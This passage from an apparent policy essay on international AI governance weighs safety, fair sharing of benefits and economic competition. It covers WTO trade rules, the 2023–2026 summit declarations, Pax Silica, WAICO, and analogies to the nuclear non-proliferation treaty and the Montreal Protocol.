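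Under Article 2.5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a rule is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows a relevant international standard and serves an objective that Article 2.2 names explicitly. Other members can rebut this presumption. A safety rule can qualify for it, but a rule whose only aim is fair distribution can't, because Article 2.2 doesn't name that objective.

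The agreement ranks neither safety nor trade above the other. Under its preamble, countries may protect health at the levels they consider appropriate, so a government can set its own safety threshold as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly or restrict trade more than necessary. For example, if two tests would catch the same dangerous models, it should use the one that restricts trade less.

Article 2.4 requires governments to base their compulsory rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective. A country that regulated foundation models might therefore have to start from ITU's benchmark. But if it wanted to stop models from helping people make biological weapons, it could reasonably argue that the benchmark, which tests understanding and reasoning, was ineffective for that purpose. The agreement allows stricter safety rules,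 but a government that adopts them gives up the presumption in its favour.

Article 12 requires other members to take account of developing countries' special needs when writing rules, so that the rules don't create unnecessary obstacles to those countries' exports. Other members also shouldn't expect developing countries to base their own regulations on international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. Preserving indigenous technology is one reason the agreement gives for departing from a standard. Developing countries can also ask for temporary exceptions from their obligations.

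Members must also take "such reasonable measures as may be available to them" to help developing countries take an active part in standards bodies. Article 11 requires them to provide technical assistance on agreed terms, with priority for the least developed countries. These duties are fairly weak. A government can take account of Nigerian exporters' needs and still require an expensive test. The attendance figures show that the duty on participation has achieved little in the three decades since the agreement took effect.

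Article 5 requires assessment fees for foreign companies to be fair compared with the fees for local ones, so a country that charges everyone $500,000 complies. Article 12 helps poorer countries to trade and regulate, but it gives no country a right to receive AI or a share of its profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people are owed much more than this.

The agreement also leaves out much of the trade in AI. It covers goods and how they are produced, but not services. It applies to an AI system inside a medical scanner, but a chatbot that a company hosts and sells by subscription may count as a service. A separate agreement covers the requirements that governments set for their own purchases. People in poor countries often use AI through hosted services, and their governments are likely to be important buyers, so Article 12 may not help in many of the cases that matter most to them.

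### Proposals from Seoul, Evian and Chapel Hill

ISO, the IEC and ITU held a summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025 and issued a joint statement. They promised to consider the social effects of AI when they write standards, learn more about how standards affect human rights, include more kinds of people, and work with companies and governments on capacity-building. The statement calls for AI that is safe and inclusive, and does not mention rivalry between countries.

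It also contains no budget, deadline or target for participation, so it would be hard to show that the three organisations had broken their promises. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries (*International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). About 270 people from 49 countries came, according to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), so roughly three-quarters of the world's countries had nobody there. A promise to double the number of SC 42 experts from low-income countries by a certain year would have been easier to check.

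AI executives made a very different proposal at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, days after the United States had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international forum on standards for advanced AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that worked closely with other democracies. Semafor reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI hoped the standards would help countries keep access to frontier models. Lehane's idea resembles the "trusted partners" scheme that leaders discussed at the same summit.

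If access to the best models depended on meeting a standard, governments and companies would have a strong reason to follow it, which the Seoul statement doesn't give them. That could make AI safer if the standard included good tests for misuse. Tying access to the standard would also give the United States great influence over everyone else's rules, and a poor country might lose access because it couldn't afford the required security. It also isn't clear that Egypt would qualify under the limit to democracies, even though its president sat next to Altman at the lunch where he made his suggestion.

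A forum for democracies would also have less standing under the WTO agreement, which defines an international body as one that organisations from all WTO members can join. If the forum excluded China, which is a WTO member, other countries would probably have no duty to base their rules on the forum's standards, and governments that used them couldn't rely on the presumption in Article 2.5. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis. That comparison suggests a wider membership, since the G20 includes China, India and Brazil.

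Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the executives' idea, but argues that governments and civil society should take part as well as companies, and that the standards should be enforceable. Its example is the Financial Action Task Force, which backs its rules against money laundering with the threat of a blacklist. It also calls for standards for how companies behave, such as whether they give application developers fair access to models and computing power. This would address part of the distribution problem, though mainly for firms that can already afford to build AI products. Google and Meta help fund Brookings, but they would probably rather avoid the enforcement it recommends.

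G20 ministers addressed standards in a statement from Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, which also included their Carolina Principles on technology policy. They want standards to support fair competition, give investors certainty and avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade. They also mention small firms' ability to trade internationally, and suggest using AI to compare countries' standards and reduce duplicate testing. If this worked, the small firm in the earlier example might pay for one assessment instead of three. But the standards part of the statement doesn't offer to fund testing in poor countries or help their experts attend meetings.

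On safety, the ministers say that market competition alongside standards can help produce secure and trustworthy models, and that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumers can judge some things well. A nurse in Lilongwe will soon notice whether a chatbot translates drug leaflets correctly, and her clinic can switch if it doesn't. But she can't tell whether the same model would help someone abroad make a virus, and switching wouldn't protect her if it did.

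## How international agreements balance the three

Most international agreements on AI mention safety, shared benefits and economic strength, so governments' priorities are clearer from what they put first, what they promise to do and what they fund. What they put first has changed a great deal since they began holding AI summits in 2023.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU prioritized safety. In the declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023), they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies and tests to address them. Only half a sentence of the declaration is about developing countries, and it welcomes policies that could help them build capacity.

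The declaration wasn't binding, but governments at the summit also backed a shared scientific report on AI safety, as Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues recount in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). The latest edition of that report is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At the next summit, in Seoul, governments agreed to launch a network of national AI safety institutes.

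The statement from the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, lists six priorities, starting with wider access to AI to reduce digital divides. The second priority includes safety alongside other qualities, such as openness and transparency. Transformer's *Leaked* had already reported that a draft of the statement barely mentioned risks and that experts called it a "wasted opportunity".

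The Paris statement leaned towards distributive justice. Fifty-eight countries endorsed it, but Britain and the United States, which has the most computing power of any country, refused. The economist Abdel-Hameed Nawar reports in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that both found the statement unclear and thought it neglected national security. According to Basu, the American vice president, JD Vance, made winning the AI race the priority at the summit and treated safety concerns as a hindrance.

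Signatories to the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 said that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The words "safety" and "risk" don't appear in the text. A short passage on security supports "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times, which helps explain why the United States signed. Nawar argues that the United States accepted the New Delhi text because it didn't constrain American policy, and had rejected the Paris text because it might lead to binding rules.

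Safety work continued outside the declaration. In New Delhi, organisations and governments also agreed to develop tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Such tests would help with safety if they covered dangerous requests as well as ordinary ones.

### What the 2026 texts commit anyone to

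On the last day of the New Delhi summit, India also signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration, the Carnegie Endowment reports. Seven countries had launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a companion text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. They also plan to act together against dumping and to protect sensitive technology from undue foreign control. The *Joint Statement* favours "pro-growth" regulation and raises the possibility of exporting AI jointly.

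China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the countries that signed the founding agreement on 16 July. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes three tasks: building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN.

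Two later texts have different priorities. In September, G20 ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which promote adopting new technology quickly. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that month, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not.

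| Text | Lead priority | Members | Concrete commitments | Money | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | Sharing benefits | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | None; takes note of voluntary platforms and guides | None | Non-binding |
| Pax Silica | Competition, through secure supply chains | 25 signatories | Cooperation on chips, minerals and investment; no targets | None in the text; three US grants of $1 million to $50 million each | Non-binding |
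| AI Opportunity Partnership | Growth and competition | 35 countries | Plans for joint research and possible joint exports | None | Non-binding |
| UN co-chairs' summary | Capacity-building | None; 163 countries sent delegations | None | None; calls for investment | Record of a discussion |
| WAICO | Capacity-building | 38 founding members | A council and secretariat; training and joint research without published targets | No sum named at the launch | Treaty |
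| Carolina Principles | Fast adoption | G20 ministers | Aims such as flexible regulation; no targets | None | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | Safety | 6 countries and 10 companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | None reported | Voluntary |

The New Delhi declaration, the UN summary and WAICO all emphasise help for poorer countries, but only Pax Silica has a published funding amount. That money is for the platform to speed up shipments, which will start with a trial at Panama's ports, according to Tanner and colleagues. The South Centre (2026), a policy organisation run by developing countries, told the UN meeting in Geneva that commitments need financing and measurable progress.

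Mozambique, for example, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and helped found WAICO. If a university in Maputo asked for a hundred advanced chips, it could cite the New Delhi signatories' support for affordable access. But the declaration does not require any signatory to provide chips, and it sets no deadline for doing so. WAICO might help, since China has separately promised training places, but the university would depend on China's decision.

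Some investment also happens outside these texts. Nawar reports that more than $250 billion for infrastructure was announced around the New Delhi summit. That is far more than any likely aid fund, but investors will spend it where they expect a return, so it could widen access in India without helping Mozambique.

None of these texts settles which aim should take priority when the aims conflict. The G20 ministers come closest, since they ask governments to count the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" among other factors when they regulate, but they don't specify how to weigh those factors. A regulator who thought a new medical model had a small chance of helping someone make a virus would know to consider the benefits lost by delaying it, but not how much danger would justify the delay.

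The largest groups of signatories have also promised the least. China, Russia, Iran and the United States were all able to endorse the New Delhi declaration because it required nothing of them. The Paris Call has far fewer signatories, but it is more specific and covers some of the most important developers, so it might improve safety more than a vague promise from 87 governments, most of which have no frontier developer to regulate.

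A commitment isn't strong just because it is in a treaty. WAICO is the only body in the table that is based on a treaty, and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. The published accounts describe how the organisation will work and what it will promote, but they mention no minimum amount of help that members must give and no safety rule they must follow.

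WAICO may also serve great-power competition, whatever its stated aims. Basu expected China to use it to build agreement among members before UN negotiations. SESEC thinks it is unclear whether members will shape WAICO's work or adopt Chinese-led standards. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, which suggests that some governments treat the two as sources of technology and investment instead of choosing a side.

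Pax Silica offers to help partners buy American products. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes "concierge" services for signatories, but notes that foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that will export American AI. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but mentions critics who call it unfocused and centred on the United States.

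In June 2026, the US order against foreign users of Anthropic's models applied to British and Japanese citizens, although both countries had signed the Pax Silica declaration six months earlier. The order was still in force when the State Department held the second Pax Silica summit that month. A promise to "endeavor" to provide access left the US government free to withdraw that access.

The UN has the widest membership but the least power to act. According to the UN Innovation Network's outline, the co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance found that countries needed "capacity, not access alone", and sustained investment to build it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the next session for May 2027 in New York. The General Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after that.

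On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). At WAICO's launch in July he had said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His November call is therefore consistent with wanting both safety and a fair say for every country. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

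American opposition is a larger obstacle. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supports a central role for the UN, and CSIS believes this is partly because it would weaken American leadership. Each country would accept a framework only if it valued what the framework offered more than its freedom to act alone.

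### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known agreement that trades technology for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept inspections. In return, other members recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, such as power reactors and medical isotopes, and promised to help them use it. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

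The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with its actual stocks of uranium and plutonium, and use cameras, seals and samples to detect tampering. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. For years they concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

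In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

It is hard to know how much of this success came from sharing technology. Germany and Japan had American military protection, which probably mattered more to them than help with reactors. Sharing also had drawbacks. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, so many other members think those five have kept only part of the bargain.

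The treaty's inspections would be difficult to copy for AI. Plutonium is scarce and heavy, and a country that gives some away has less of it, whereas anyone with a model's parameters can copy them onto a drive and still have the original. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres but would find it much harder to establish what the chips had been used for or where every copy of a model had gone. Many models are also dual-use, so inspectors couldn't simply sort them into peaceful and dangerous ones.

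The nuclear treaty also places the heaviest restrictions on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty on the same pattern would restrict Mozambique, which isn't close to building a frontier model, while the United States and China continued to build them. That could slow the spread of dangerous systems later, but it would barely reduce the largest present risk.

### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals. China and India did not join at first because the rules would have imposed costs on industries they were only beginning to build.

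In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer members' extra costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol. Suppose a refrigerator factory needed $1 million of new equipment to keep using CFCs, or $3 million to switch to a safer chemical. The fund could pay the $2 million difference. Poorer countries also had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, while rich ones had to stop by 1996. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

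Donors and recipients share control of the fund. Its committee has seven rich and seven developing countries, and a vote passes only with a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. The recipients can therefore block a decision, which is more influence than any of the 2026 AI texts gives a poor country over money or chips.

Members report how much of each chemical they make, import and export, and restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Scientists can check the reports by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

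Every UN member has joined the protocol, and countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally controlled. In 2022 scientists expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040. The fund was only part of the reason for this success. Chemical companies also developed affordable substitutes, so countries could stop using CFCs and still have refrigerators. A government that stopped building frontier AI would have no equally good substitute for the military or economic lead it hoped to gain.

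Secret AI training wouldn't leave a trace in the air either. A large data centre uses a noticeable amount of electricity, but a satellite image of its cooling equipment wouldn't show whether engineers were training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers.

The principle of paying extra costs applies much better to AI. An AI fund could pay for Ethiopian auditors, a shared African testing laboratory or the staff of a regulator in Maputo. Donors could estimate these costs fairly easily, and the spending would make AI safer as well as fairer. For 2024 to 2026, governments gave the Multilateral Fund a budget of $965 million, or about $320 million a year. A similar sum would pay for many auditors, though it would be small compared with the cost of the largest AI training runs.

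Such a fund would cover the cost of following the rules, but supporters of distributive justice also want people to receive a share of the gains. Mozambique, for example, could have excellent regulators while its clinics couldn't afford the models those regulators had approved.

### Certifying countries and building a treaty

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to give countries a reason to enforce AI safety standards. An international body would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions whose governments enforced them on their own companies. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips.

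Civil aviation works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can restrict flights by airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. The arrangement respects national sovereignty more than direct international licensing would, because each government regulates its own companies.

The incentive is stronger for countries that trade more. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adequate AI regulator costs $50 million a year to run. A country that sells participating states $10 billion of goods made with AI will pay for one, but a country that sells them $20 million won't, and might lose access to chips as a result. The proposal therefore needs something like the Multilateral Fund to avoid penalising countries for being poor.

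Certification could begin with a few large markets, which makes it more practical than a treaty that needs everyone's agreement. It would put less pressure on the United States and China than on other countries, since both have large home markets and China is developing its own chips. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which is a large part of what the two powers compete over.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, propose a broader treaty. Like the UN's climate convention, it would start with shared goals, and governments would add separate agreements called protocols later. The goals are to share AI's benefits, reduce global risks and make decisions inclusively. They suggest negotiating a safety protocol early, with four levels of risk:

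| Risk to global public safety | International rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No shared restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until better safeguards exist |

If an AI system's risk exceeded the top threshold, no benefit would justify going ahead. Below that threshold, governments would accept a global risk only if the global benefits were large enough. To set the limits, Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest drawing on standards from other industries, such as the usual requirement that a nuclear plant have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of severe core damage each year. When scientists disagree about how dangerous a system is, regulators would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates.

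The joint laboratory would serve all three priorities by ending the race to build the most powerful permitted systems and running those systems for purposes the whole world shared. But the United States and China would have to give up the systems that people who put competition first most want to own. They would also have to trust inspections that Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit aren't ready, because researchers have yet to develop much of the technology for monitoring how others use computing power.

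The proposal addresses a weakness in Trager's plan by creating an international agency that would license and audit AI systems directly in countries that had no qualified body of their own. An Ethiopian company could then get certified without waiting for its government to train hundreds of auditors, though somebody would have to fund the agency.

Negotiating safety first could weaken the bargain, however. If poor countries accepted the safety rules in the first year and negotiations on benefits then took ten more, they would have given up much of their bargaining power before receiving anything in return. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that governments can pursue several protocols at once and that safety need not take precedence. They also argue that promises to redistribute AI's gains are more credible when companies and states make them before the gains arrive, which is a good reason not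 to delay them.

An AI safety protocol could follow the ozone agreement, whose members acknowledged in the treaty that poorer countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. The protocol could postpone a poor country's costly duties until a fund had paid for its regulator. It could still ban the most dangerous systems everywhere from the start, because a poor country such as Mozambique would lose very little by agreeing not to build them.

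### Whether conditions on benefits are fair

If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that everyone has a claim to benefit from AI, rich countries can't fairly offer those benefits in exchange for compliance, as they do in all these bargains. An employer who owes a worker her wages can't withhold them until she agrees to new rules. The people who lose out may also have had no part in the decision. If Mozambique's government refused to sign a treaty, a nurse in Maputo would lose a diagnostic tool because of a decision by officials she might have voted against.

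The best reply is that some conditions protect other people rather than demand something in exchange. A pharmacist who requires a prescription for morphine isn't denying that the patient should have it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim is also pro tanto, so a serious enough danger can outweigh it. A donor could therefore reasonably insist on monitoring a university's advanced chips, even if the university had a strong claim to them.

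This reply justifies only conditions that reduce the danger of what is being shared. An app that identifies cassava disease is no more dangerous in a country that has rejected a frontier safety treaty, so a donor who withheld it would be using farmers as leverage. The reply also does not justify conditions that serve the donor's own interests, such as requiring recipients to buy American chips or vote with China at the UN.

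Donors could still bargain with whatever they offer beyond what they owe. If a country is owed $100 million a year in benefits, a donor who offers that sum in return for a signature is selling the country what already belongs to it. But the donor could fairly offer another $50 million for adopting safety rules, as long as the country gets the $100 million either way. The philosophical case doesn't establish how much is owed, so donors would have a strong incentive to call most of their help a bonus. It would be easier to agree on a list of low-risk benefits, such as internet access, medical tools and training, that countries would receive unconditionally.

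People who share Nagel's view would see much less of a problem. If rich countries owe foreigners only help with urgent needs, they may attach conditions to almost everything else, as they do in trade agreements. Even on that view, they couldn't fairly make access to a treatment for a deadly disease depend on whether a government signs the agreement.

A fair condition must also be one the recipient can meet. Ethiopia has so few accredited auditors that requiring it to certify its AI systems amounts to a refusal unless somebody pays to train more. The countries that set the conditions should also follow them. If the American government asked Mozambique to accept outside inspections but exempted developers in California, it would be asking for restraint from the country that posed less danger.
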